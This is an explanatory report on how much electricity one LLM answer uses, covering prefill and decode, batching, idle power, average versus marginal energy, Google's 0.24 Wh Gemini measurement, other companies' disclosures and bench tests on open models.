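# The energy and water used by one more AI answer, and what they mean for how models are deployed

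## How answering a prompt uses electricity

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A person or another program sends it a message, called a prompt, and the model returns an answer. It handles text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Running a finished model is called inference, as distinct from training, the much longer calculation that produces the model. Inference mostly takes place in data centres, on servers that each hold several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once. A company trains a model once and then runs it for as long as people use it, and Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, put inference at up to 90 per cent of the energy a model uses over its life.

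The energy used for one answer is usually given in watt-hours (Wh). One watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or 3,600 joules. In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) collected published figures and, where they could, adjusted them to the same type of chip. The figures ranged from 0.04 Wh to 20.9 Wh. Much of that spread reflects real differences in energy use, because a short reply from a small model takes far less computation than a long piece of reasoning from a large one. The rest arises because researchers use the same name for different measurements.

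### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Suppose a server receives a prompt of 500 tokens. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all 500 tokens in parallel. For each token it computes a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it will need when computing every later token. The server keeps these numbers in the GPU's memory, in the KV cache. Prefill ends by producing the first token of the answer. In the second stage, called decode, the model generates the remaining tokens one at a time. At each step it adds the latest token's keys and values to the cache, then uses the whole cache to generate the next token. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes about 300 passes through the model, compared with one for the prompt.

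That difference explains most of the gap in energy use between reading and writing. On every pass, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, from memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means moving 16 gigabytes. Prefill moves the parameters once for the whole prompt, while decode moves them again for every token. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) explain in *The Cost of Context* that calculation speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode. A GPU therefore runs close to full power briefly while it reads, then well below full power for much longer while it writes.

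In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured the power drawn by an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU. The chip drew about 559 watts while it read four prompts of 2,048 tokens and produced one token for each. It averaged about 273 watts over runs that continued to 128 tokens per request. Despite the lower power during writing, about 90 per cent of the energy for 512-token answers was used after the first token.

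Ruf and Detyniecki found that writing a token took about 850 times as much energy as reading one when the prompt had 1,000 tokens, and about 750 times as much when it had 112,000. They ran a model with 8 billion parameters on an older chip, the A100, one request at a time. A commercial service handles many requests together, so each fetch of the model's parameters serves many requests. This should make the ratio much smaller, though writing a token still takes more energy than reading one.

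Long prompts are the exception. Even at 750 to one, reading 112,000 tokens takes as much energy as writing about 150, which is little compared with writing an essay but a lot compared with a one-line reply. The work of prefill also grows faster than the prompt's length, because the model relates every token to every earlier one. Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, measured the time and energy a mid-sized model from the French company Mistral used on prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, and fitted an equation that includes the square of the prompt's length. By that equation, a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt takes about 0.45 Wh, a tenth of it for reading the prompt. With a 200,000-token prompt, the total is about 5.9 Wh, nearly four-fifths of it for reading. These figures cover only the GPUs, again with one request at a time.

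Prompts of that length used to be rare but are now common because of agents, systems in which a model works through a job in many steps and receives the growing record of earlier steps each time. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues report that agents have pushed the median prompt from roughly 1,000 tokens to 68,000. Providers avoid much of the repeated reading by prefix caching, which keeps the KV cache for text the model has already processed. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues calculate that this removes 93 per cent of the prefill energy. But the server still has to pass the larger cache through the chip for each new token, so an agent's request takes 4.8 times the energy of an ordinary one even with caching, and 13 times without it.

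### Sharing a server

Moving 16 gigabytes to produce one token for one user is inefficient, so servers process requests in batches. They fetch the parameters once and apply them to the next token of every request in the batch. Current serving software uses continuous batching, in which a new request joins as soon as another finishes. Memory limits the batch size because each request needs room for its own KV cache. The delay users will accept also limits it, because each token takes slightly longer as the batch grows. Within those limits, batching cut energy per token three- to fivefold in the tests reported in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

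Batching also lets requests share the electricity that a chip uses regardless of what it is computing. Chung and colleagues divide a chip's consumption into static power, which it draws whenever it is on, and dynamic power, which it draws for calculating and moving data. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured static power. An H100, a GPU with a 700-watt maximum, drew 72 watts with nothing running and 122 watts once a program had opened a session on it, before doing any work. The newer B200, with a 1,000-watt maximum, drew 182 and 234 watts in the same two states. The size of the model made no difference, and an idle GPU holding a model with 7 billion parameters drew within 0.03 watts of what it drew holding an empty block of memory of about the same size.

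The extra 50 watts or so comes from the chip's high clock speed. By default, Nvidia's software runs the chip at full speed as soon as a program opens a session and keeps it there so that the first request does not have to wait. A driver setting that Nvidia added in late 2025 removes nearly all of the extra draw, and Vadari measured no slowdown from it on the two types of chip tested. Operators could therefore avoid some of the electricity use they treat as fixed by changing the default.

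GPUs account for only part of the power a server draws when idle. Eight idle H100s at 122 watts each draw about 1 kW, but *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates in its appendix that a GPU server sized for peak demand draws 2 to 4 kW when idle, including its processors, memory, fans and networking.

How much this matters depends on how often loaded machines sit idle. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded 756 GPUs at a university for 31 days. While programs were running on them, the GPUs used 10.7 per cent of their energy during stretches of five seconds or more with almost no activity. When the researchers replayed request patterns derived from OpenAI, Azure and the Chinese model family Qwen on their own machines, the idle share ranged from 7 to 65 per cent. The replays kept the number of GPUs fixed, so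 an operator that moves machines between models as demand shifts would waste less.

### What a figure includes

Most laboratory measurements count only the GPUs, but a provider's electricity bill covers much more. The equipment and activities that a figure covers are its measurement boundary. The boundary in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes the AI chips, the host machine's processors and memory, the idle machines that Google holds in reserve, and the building's overhead. It excludes the internet connection, the user's device and model training.

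For the building, the industry uses power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. The excess over 1 goes mainly on cooling and on losses in power conversion. Google reports 1.09 across its fleet, and Oviedo and colleagues work with a range of 1.05 to 1.40 for large operators. At a PUE of 1.2, a server that draws 7 kW costs the data centre 8.4 kW. (Water has a similar ratio, water usage effectiveness, in litres per kilowatt-hour.)

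### Average and marginal energy

Estimates of the energy of one prompt can differ even when they use the same boundary, because some measure average energy and others marginal energy. Average energy is a service's total energy divided by the number of answers it gave. Marginal energy is the extra energy that one more answer causes. In the short run, this is the additional energy used by servers that are already on. In the long run, it also includes the energy used by servers that the operator adds to meet the extra demand.

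An invented example shows how much these can differ. A server draws 4 kW with no requests and 7 kW with 100 in progress. Its power rises in a straight line between those points, and each request lasts 10 seconds. These figures are plausible for a server with eight GPUs. Oviedo and colleagues assume a maximum of 10.2 kW for one with H100s, and about 70 per cent of that when it is busy. An idle draw of 4 kW is at the high end.

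With 100 requests in progress, the server draws 7 kW and finishes 10 answers a second, so each answer uses an average of 700 joules, or 0.19 Wh. One more request adds 30 watts for 10 seconds, which is 300 joules, or 0.08 Wh. With only 10 requests in progress, the server draws 4.3 kW and finishes one answer a second, so the average rises to 4,300 joules, or 1.19 Wh, but one more request still adds 300 joules.

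| Requests in progress | Power | Answers per second | Average energy | Short-run marginal energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 kW | 1 | 1.19 Wh | 0.08 Wh |
| 50 | 5.5 kW | 5 | 0.31 Wh | 0.08 Wh |
| 100 | 7.0 kW | 10 | 0.19 Wh | 0.08 Wh |

The last two columns differ only because of the 4 kW of static power, which the server draws whether or not the extra request arrives.

Over a longer period, an extra answer uses more electricity because operators add servers to maintain spare capacity for surges in demand. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 servers and plans for an average of 50 requests at a time on each, which together produce 5,000 answers a second. If demand rises by 1 per cent, the existing servers at first handle the 50 extra answers a second at 0.08 Wh each. This reduces the spare capacity, so the operator installs 10 more servers to restore it. These draw 55 kW in total, which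 is 1,100 joules, or 0.31 Wh, per extra answer. This equals the average energy per answer at the planned level of use, because each new server adds its own 4 kW of static power. In practice the two figures match only approximately, because servers come in whole units and a large fleet needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one.

Real machines also depart from the straight line. In *JouleShare*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran groups of eight requests on a GPU, in every possible combination, and subtracted idle power from the readings. The eight requests used 1,989 joules on average when the server handled them as one batch, and 8,532 joules when it handled them one after another. Because idle power was excluded, the saving is entirely in dynamic energy. A request that joins a busy batch therefore adds much less energy than one that arrives at an empty chip, whereas on the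 invented server both add the same amount.

The experiment also tested the common practice of dividing a batch's energy among its requests in proportion to their token counts. In one group of eight requests, this method assigned 2,528 joules to a request with an 8,254-token prompt. But that request added an average of 975 joules across all the orders in which the eight could have joined the batch.

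Such measurements of marginal energy are rare, and published "per prompt" figures are almost all averages. Elsworth and colleagues divide the energy of Google's machines by the number of prompts. Their figure for the "median" prompt is also an average, because they rank Google's models by average energy per prompt and report the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. In Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face objected to the figure that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published for an "average" query, saying a rigorous answer would have to be a range. Oviedo and colleagues start from fully busy servers and multiply the total for a fleet by 1.31 to allow for uneven demand, spare machines and networking. Their method comes closer than most published figures to long-run marginal energy.

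Researchers disagree about whether to include idle power in the energy figure for a prompt. Luo and colleagues leave it out because it does not depend on which requests run. Elsworth and colleagues include it because a fast, reliable service needs machines standing by. Each approach is right for the question it addresses. A person deciding whether to send one more message, or a provider deciding whether to run low-priority work on machines that would otherwise sit idle, needs the short-run marginal figure. A company reporting last year's footprint needs the average, the only one of the three that adds up to the total. Anyone forecasting the electricity demand of a growing service, or deciding whether to switch on a feature for millions of people, needs the long-run figure.

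The energy a provider saves by shortening answers depends on how it uses the freed server time. Suppose the invented server starts with 100 requests in progress and its answers become half as long, taking 5 seconds each. If the same number of people ask questions, 50 requests are in progress at any moment, the server draws 5.5 kW, and the average energy per answer falls from 0.19 to 0.15 Wh. If the provider instead fills the freed time with other users' requests, or combines the work on half its servers and switches off the rest, the average falls to 0.10 Wh, more than doubling the saving per answer.

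## What companies have measured in their own data centres

A researcher with a GPU can measure the energy one prompt uses on it, but only the operator of a service knows how full its batches are, how many machines stand by for a surge and how many prompts arrive in a day. Google is the only large AI company that has published a measurement made with that knowledge. In August 2025, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt to Gemini Apps, the company's AI assistant, used 0.24 Wh in May of that year. Crownhart (2025) called this the most transparent estimate yet from a big AI company in *In a first, Google has released data*, published in MIT Technology Review. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, gathered 132 published energy figures for AI tasks and found that only Google's fully counts idle machines.

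### How Google measured a prompt

Google's unit of measurement is one serving computer, which consists of a host tray with ordinary processors and memory and one or more trays of AI chips. Elsworth and colleagues listed every model behind Gemini Apps, including the supporting models that score, classify and route prompts. From Google's job records they identified the machines that ran each model, and they read the power of each tray at its power supply. They also recorded how long each machine worked for the model and for how much of that time it sat idle. Then, for each model, they added up four quantities over every machine and every hour:

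- total energy = machine power × total time × PUE
- overhead energy = machine power × total time × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = idle power × idle time
- active energy = total energy − overhead energy − idle energy

They split the active energy between the AI chips and the host in proportion to the power each drew. Finally, they divided each amount by the number of prompts the model handled in the same period, which was at least a day.

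Suppose a machine spends 24 hours on one model at an average of 2 kW, including four idle hours at 1 kW, in a building with a PUE of 1.09. It accounts for 52.3 kWh, of which 4.3 kWh is overhead, 4 kWh is idle energy and 44 kWh is active energy. If it answers 218,000 prompts that day, each one uses 0.24 Wh. The numbers in this example are invented, but Google's real total for May 2025 came to the same amount:

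| Component | Wh per prompt | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 10% |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 8% |
| Total | 0.24 | |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated the energy per prompt that a typical laboratory method would have given for the same service. To imitate a benchmark on very busy machines, they counted only the working chips in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt, and got 0.10 Wh.

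The gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh has two causes of similar size. Chips at the most efficient sites used 0.10 Wh per prompt against 0.14 Wh across the fleet, a factor of 1.4. The host, the idle machines and the building add a further factor of 1.72. MIT Technology Review had earlier doubled GPU readings to allow for this other equipment, which was a little too much. Bahi uses Google's 1.72 to adjust figures that cover only the chips, and points out that it raises Google's own 0.10 Wh to just 0.17 Wh. Correcting a bench result for the missing equipment will therefore still underestimate a real service's energy use, unless the service keeps its chips as busy as the bench did.

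### Which prompt is the median

Google's "median" is the average energy per prompt of the model that handles the middle prompt. A true median would require measuring the energy of each prompt, which Google's method does not do.

An invented service with three models shows what the figure can hide.

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 40% | 0.10 Wh |
| Medium | 35% | 0.24 Wh |
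| Large | 25% | 2.00 Wh |

The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the service reports a median of 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.62 Wh, and the large model uses 80 per cent of the electricity. If the large model's energy per prompt doubled, the mean would rise to 1.12 Wh and the median would stay at 0.24 Wh. If about a tenth of all prompts moved from the medium model to the small one, the small model would serve more than half of them. The median would then drop to 0.10 Wh, although no machine had become more efficient and the mean had barely changed.

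Each model's average also combines very different requests, such as a one-line question and a request to summarise a long contract. Google did not publish the models' names or the number of tokens in the prompts and answers, so nobody outside the company can tell what sort of exchange the 0.24 Wh describes. It is also unclear how the energy used by supporting models is counted in the average of the model that writes the answer.

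Elsworth and colleagues say they chose the median because the mean is too sensitive to small groups of prompts, such as those with very high token counts or those sent to a little-used model, and these groups change a lot over time. That is a good reason to choose the median for telling an ordinary user how much energy an ordinary prompt uses. But working out a service's total electricity use from the number of prompts requires the mean. Google has not published the mean, although it could calculate it from the total energy and prompt count it worked out for every model.

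Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, simulated six types of request, from general chat to deep problem solving, on four designs based on large open models. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh, or 2.7 times as much. The tenth of requests that used the most energy took 58 per cent of the electricity, and the top hundredth took 23 per cent. They assumed the mix of requests, so the ratio of 2.7 does not carry over directly to Gemini. If it did, Google's mean would be about 0.65 Wh. Their median was close to Google's even though they had not fitted the simulation to it. This makes the simulation more believable for ordinary chat than for the requests that use the most energy, where they had no company figure to check against.

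Garland and Heneghan estimate that multiplying a typical figure per message by the number of messages a university's staff and students send currently understates the electricity used by a factor of about 3.4. Part of the shortfall comes from using a median instead of a mean, and part from the extra model calls that agents make without the user seeing them.

For heavy users of agents, the error is far larger. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather tallied eight weeks of his own use. At published rates per chat prompt, his 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh, but estimates based on the 3.2 billion tokens his agents processed ranged from 70 to 330 kWh. For this reason, Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that companies should report energy per completed task. Google's figure fairly describes a chat assistant in 2025,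 but it should not be applied to software that works on a job for an hour.

### The 33-fold fall

Elsworth and colleagues applied the same method to May 2024 and found that the median prompt had used 33 times as much energy. They attribute the fall to software, with a factor of 23 from improvements to the models and a factor of 1.4 from better use of the machines. These multiply to about 32 rather than 33 because of rounding. They do not show how they separated the two effects.

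Google's figures imply that the median Gemini prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, which is surprisingly high. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated that a ChatGPT prompt used about 3 Wh, less than half as much, and later analysts cut his estimate to about a tenth by assuming newer hardware and shorter answers. Gemini may have been much less efficient at the time, or the median prompt may have gone to an unusually energy-intensive model. It is hard to tell without knowing which model it was.

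The same doubt applies to the whole comparison, because the product kept its name but the models behind it may have changed. Google's list of the techniques behind its gains includes distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one. Google used it to make its Flash and Flash-Lite models. Replacing a large model with a small one saves energy, and so does moving enough users to a more efficient model that the median prompt goes to that model. Neither change means that the same model now runs on one thirty-third of the electricity. Typical prompts and answers may also have become longer or shorter.

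Vahdat and Dean (2025), writing for Google in *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, say that answers improved over the same year in which energy per median prompt fell 33-fold. If so, comparing energy per prompt across the year is reasonable from the user's side, since someone asking Gemini a question received a better answer for much less energy. The comparison is weaker evidence of how fast the engineering is improving, and a still weaker basis for projecting the next fall. In a footnote, Vahdat and Dean acknowledge that energy per median prompt may change with new models and with the way people use chatbots, and that no independent third party has verified the data.

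### Carbon before and after clean-energy purchases

Google also reported that the median prompt emits 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent. Mytton notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that the company metered the energy but calculated the emissions from fleet-wide averages. The choice of average matters a great deal because companies can count emissions from electricity in two ways. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the grid where the data centre operates. Market-based accounting subtracts the clean electricity that the company has contracted to buy, even if other power plants supplied the data centre at the time.

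In 2024, Google's electricity had location-based average emissions of 345 grams of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Subtracting 251 grams for the company's clean-energy purchases gives a market-based average of 94 grams. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure throughout, but they also reported the location-based one, so readers can recalculate the emissions with it.

| | Market-based | Location-based |
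|---|---|---|
| Emissions per kWh | 94 g | 345 g |
| Electricity for one prompt (0.24 Wh) | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| With the share for making the hardware (0.010 g) | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

The accounting method also affects the trend. Google says total emissions per prompt fell 44-fold over the year, and emissions from electricity alone fell 47-fold. The 47-fold figure combines a 33-fold fall in energy with a drop in the market-based average from 135 to 94 grams. The location-based average fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so by that method electricity emissions fell about 35-fold. Energy efficiency accounts for most of the fall under either method.

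Supporters of market-based accounting say it gives companies a reason to pay for new wind, solar and other clean plants, and Google signed contracts for more than 12 GW of clean energy in 2025. Garland and Heneghan object that data centres need power at every hour and that renewable certificates do not necessarily reduce the emissions caused by extra demand. According to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), Google's electricity use grew by 37 per cent in 2025 while its electricity-related emissions fell by 3 per cent. Its total emissions rose by 18 per cent, largely because of chip and server manufacturing.

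Neither average measures the effect of one more prompt. That effect depends on which power plants raise their output to meet the extra load, and in many places and at many times of day those plants burn gas.

### What Google left out

The study covers text prompts only. Savannah Goodman, who leads Google's advanced energy laboratories, told reporters that text was the most consistent request the company had received, and that researchers had little agreement on how to measure even that, according to Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts*. This is a fair reason to start with text. But more than a year later, Google has not published matching figures for images or video, which Bahi's collection suggests use several times to several hundred times as much energy as a short chat answer.

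The measurements also leave out training. A user deciding whether to send a prompt can ignore it, because the company has already trained the model, but a full account of the service has to include it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is still a small amount of electricity, but it suggests that development could use about as much energy as answering.

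Google excludes the internet connection because it does not control it, and treats traffic inside the data centre as negligible for a text prompt. Oviedo and colleagues allow 10 per cent for the data-centre network. Adding this would raise Google's figure from 0.24 Wh to about 0.26 Wh, an increase much smaller than the difference between a median and a mean.

The Decoder, a technology news site, also criticised Google for comparing one prompt with nine seconds of television, because almost nobody sends just one prompt. Elsworth and colleagues accept that efficiency matters because of the scale of use. But they do not report the number of prompts, and readers cannot calculate Gemini's total electricity use without that number and the mean energy per prompt.

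### What the other companies have published

In June 2025, two months before Google's study, Sam Altman wrote in his blog post "The Gentle Singularity" that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours", which he compared to running an oven for a little over a second. He did not explain how the figure was measured, what it included, when the data were collected, what counted as a query, or whether "average" meant the mean.

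If Altman's 0.34 Wh is for a typical query, it fits well with other evidence. Bahi found five estimates for mainstream chat services in 2025 and 2026 (Google's measurement, Altman's statement and three outside calculations), all between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. If 0.34 Wh is a true mean that includes long reasoning, it is rather low, less than half of Garland and Heneghan's simulated mean. The agreement among the five estimates is decent evidence that a short chat answer used a few tenths of a watt-hour in 2025, but it adds little support for using Altman's figure to calculate OpenAI's total electricity use.

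Neither Google nor OpenAI has updated its per-prompt figure. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) contain no new one, and Google's sustainability site still relies on the comparison of May 2024 with May 2025. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (August 2026) gives benchmark throughput per kilowatt for the company's new chip, not the energy used by a ChatGPT answer. In September 2026 Altman offered a new comparison for water use, but he gave it from memory and warned that it might be wrong, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water*.

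Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have not published a measured energy figure for an answer. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft published a simulation. The French company Mistral published emissions and water use per answer from a life-cycle study, but not energy use. According to Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026), no AI company has published how the energy use of its models compares.

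| Company | Energy per answer | Company-wide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 Wh, "median" text prompt, May 2025, metered | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.34 Wh, "average" query, June 2025, no method | None as of August 2026 |
| Microsoft | None measured; simulation only | Yes |
| Meta | None | Yes |
| Amazon | None | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | None as of August 2026 |

The last column comes from *AI Giants Are Quiet on Climate in Sign of Post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026), which found that OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions data or sustainability report, even as both prepared to sell shares to the public. A California law, SB 253, began to take effect in November 2026. It requires companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion to report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1) and from the energy they buy (Scope 2).

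The law will probably reveal less about AI than its supporters hope. An AI company that rents servers may report much of the electricity behind its answers as a purchased service, under a separate heading called Scope 3. A recent federal appeals court ruling could also make AI's full footprint harder to track, according to Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026). Company carbon totals, under any heading, also combine inference with training and everything else the company does.

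Business customers can get slightly more data. Google Cloud's carbon reports cover use of the Gemini models through its programming interface, so customers can see the emissions for their own accounts, but not per prompt or per user. Garland and Heneghan, looking for data that a university could use, found that Microsoft's equivalent dashboard for its office software leaves out Copilot, the software's built-in AI assistant.

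## Bench tests on open models

Outsiders cannot repeat Google's measurement, but they can measure open models, whose parameters anyone can download. In a bench test, a researcher runs the model on a known chip with a fixed set of requests and changes one thing at a time. This separates causes that a company's fleet average mixes together. It also leaves out conditions that make a real service less efficient, such as quiet hours and spare machines.

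### How a bench test works

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used. The tester reads this counter before and after running the model and takes the difference. The counter updates only at intervals, so very short runs give unreliable readings. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) had the model write at least 200 tokens in every run and repeated each measurement ten times.

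The start and end of a test distort the result as well. The batch is still filling when the first requests arrive and empties as the last ones finish, so the chip runs part-loaded and each token takes more energy. Chung and colleagues, who run the ML.ENERGY project at the University of Michigan, therefore wait for a steady state in which the batch stays full, and use only the energy and tokens from that period:

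- energy per token = GPU energy ÷ tokens written
- energy per answer = energy per token × average tokens in an answer

Suppose a GPU draws 600 watts for 100 seconds and generates 400,000 tokens. It uses 60,000 joules, or 0.15 joules per token, so an answer of 600 tokens takes 90 joules, or 0.025 Wh. The total includes the energy used to read prompts, so the figure per generated token does too.

A January 2026 study by Chung and colleagues covered 46 models, seven tasks and 1,858 configurations on Nvidia's H100 and newer B200 chips. Three of the tasks used only text: ordinary chat, graduate-level science questions answered with reasoning switched on, and filling gaps in computer code. In the other four, models answered questions about images or videos, or generated them. The researchers ran each text model on vLLM, an open-source serving program common in commercial services, and varied the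 batch size and number of GPUs. They based most comparisons between models on each model's lowest-energy configuration, so their figures are close to a minimum, and a service with uneven demand would use more.

They also counted only the GPUs. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a whole server and found that its GPUs used only 55 to 59 per cent of the energy. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) found that GPUs used 97 per cent of the measured energy on one server and about half on another. The GPUs' share depends heavily on the rest of the server, so a multiplier from one server can be badly wrong for another.

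### What changes the energy per token

**Batch size.** Chung and colleagues measured a three- to fivefold saving from larger batches, but the gains shrink once the chip is busy. For a Qwen coding model with 30 billion parameters, they had nearly stopped at a batch size of about 512 requests. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger model spread over eight B200s, they continued up to the largest batch that fitted in memory.

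The saving is much larger when starting from a single request. Chkir and colleagues cut energy per token by up to 87 per cent by processing eight requests at once instead of one, close to the 87.5 per cent that perfect sharing would save. In *From Prompts to Power* (Caravaca, Cuevas and Cuevas, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 21.7 Wh to answer one prompt on 16 GPUs and 60.4 Wh to answer 100 prompts together. That is 0.6 Wh each, a thirty-sixth of the energy used for a prompt answered alone. The batch took 29.4 seconds and the single prompt took 15.4.

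**Mixture of experts.** In a dense model, every parameter takes part in producing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its parameters into groups, called experts, and uses only a few experts for each token. One such Qwen 3 model has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. Chung and colleagues found that it needed 28 per cent as much energy per token as a dense Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters. But all the parameters must still be in memory. A Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters uses only 22 billion per token, yet it took more energy than the dense 32-billion model because it had to run on more GPUs.

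**Precision.** Most of these tests store each parameter in 16 bits. Using 8 bits halves the data to be moved and allows faster arithmetic, but adds steps to convert numbers between formats. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, the 8-bit versions used more energy in all seven of Chung and colleagues' comparisons, by a median of 30 per cent, because the GPU has too little work to benefit from the faster arithmetic. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, they used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by a median of 11 per cent.

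Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TokenPowerBench*, found a larger saving of about 30 per cent for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Their benchmark records power for the GPUs and the whole server, and splits it between reading the prompt and writing the answer. Serving models with vLLM or Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM used 25 to 40 per cent less energy per token than with Transformers, a general-purpose library.

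**Chip generation and speed.** Newer chips do more calculations per joule. Chung and colleagues compared the B200 and H100 with the typical gap between tokens limited to 50, 100 or 250 milliseconds. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, with a median saving of 35 per cent. A tight limit can reverse the advantage because it keeps batches small. At 50 milliseconds, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model used 33 per cent less energy on eight H100s than on two B200s. Splitting the work over eight chips made each step fast enough to serve 192 requests at a time, compared with 64 on the B200s.

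Memory limits the batch in the same way. On one H100, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b left room for only 64 requests at once. A second H100 made room for 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68 per cent. One B200, which has more than twice the memory of an H100, had enough room, and a second only added overhead.

These factors explain why a model's size is a poor guide to its energy use. Caravaca and his co-authors made more than 32,500 measurements on 155 model designs and 21 GPU set-ups, and found that the number of parameters accounted for only about half of the variation in energy per prompt.

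Models that took video as input used 1.3 to 15 times as much energy per token as text-only models from the same family, partly because the GPU sat idle while CPUs prepared the frames. Generating one video took 26 to 1,160 kJ (7 to 322 Wh), depending largely on its resolution and length.

### Why longer answers use more energy per token

A long answer obviously uses more energy than a short one, but each of its tokens also uses more. Chung and colleagues showed this with Qwen 3 32B, a dense model that can answer with or without reasoning, on one B200:

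| | Chat, no reasoning | Science questions, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens written | 627 | 7,035 |
| Largest batch | 512 | 128 |
| Energy per token at a batch of 128 | 0.209 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per token at the largest batch | 0.151 J | 0.312 J |
| Energy per answer | 95 J (0.026 Wh) | 2,192 J (0.61 Wh) |

The reasoning answer was 11 times as long and took 23 times the energy, because energy per token doubled.

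That doubling has two causes of similar size. First, a long answer builds up a large KV cache, so the chip can hold only 128 requests at once instead of 512. Cutting the chat batch to 128 raises its energy per token from 0.151 to 0.209 joules, a factor of 1.4. Second, even at the same batch size, long answers use 1.5 times as much energy per token as chat. The chip reads the parameters once per step for the whole batch, but it reads each request's cache separately, and long answers have bigger caches.

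Caravaca and his co-authors found the same pattern across many models. Lengthening the answer from 100 to 900 tokens, with a 100-token prompt, raised energy use 11-fold, while lengthening the prompt from 100 to 900 tokens, with a 100-token answer, raised it only 2.2-fold.

The effect on energy per token nearly disappears when a server handles one request at a time. Luo and colleagues gave competition mathematics problems to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning on and then off, and energy per token differed by less than 1 per cent. A single request has no others to displace, and reading the model's parameters takes far more energy than reading one cache.

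Their test also measures the effect of reasoning more cleanly, because it used the same questions with reasoning on and off. On problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, reasoning raised the average output from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and the energy by 76 per cent. On an easier set it raised the energy by 21 per cent. The model wrote thousands of tokens even with reasoning off, presumably because it worked through the problem in the answer. The 23-fold difference for Qwen 3 32B therefore comes partly from comparing science questions with chat.

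AI Energy Score, a project that rates models by their energy use, found that reasoning models used 100 times as much energy on average as models that lacked reasoning or had it disabled, according to Bloomberg's *The Rise of AI Reasoning Models Comes With a Big Energy Tradeoff* (2025). Reasoning can thus increase energy use by anything from a fifth to a hundredfold, depending mainly on how much the model would have written without it.

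### One request at a time or many

AI Energy Score, led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce, runs every model on H100s with a batch size of one, so that differences in batch tuning don't affect the comparison. Chung and colleagues object that a single request leaves most of the GPU unused, which inflates the figures and makes them unrepresentative of real services.

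Elsworth and colleagues compared published results for Llama 3.1 70B and found that energy per prompt differed about sixfold between two tests, at 1.7 Wh (about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour) and 0.28 Wh (about 3,600). They expect a batch size of one to raise energy per prompt. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that figures based on conditions unlike those of a large service overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times.

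The AI Energy Score leaderboard does not measure the energy of a commercial answer. In its December 2025 tests, SmolLM3, a model with only 3 billion parameters, used 12.8 Wh per query in one class of task. That is more than 50 times Google's figure for the median Gemini prompt, although the models behind Gemini are almost certainly much larger.

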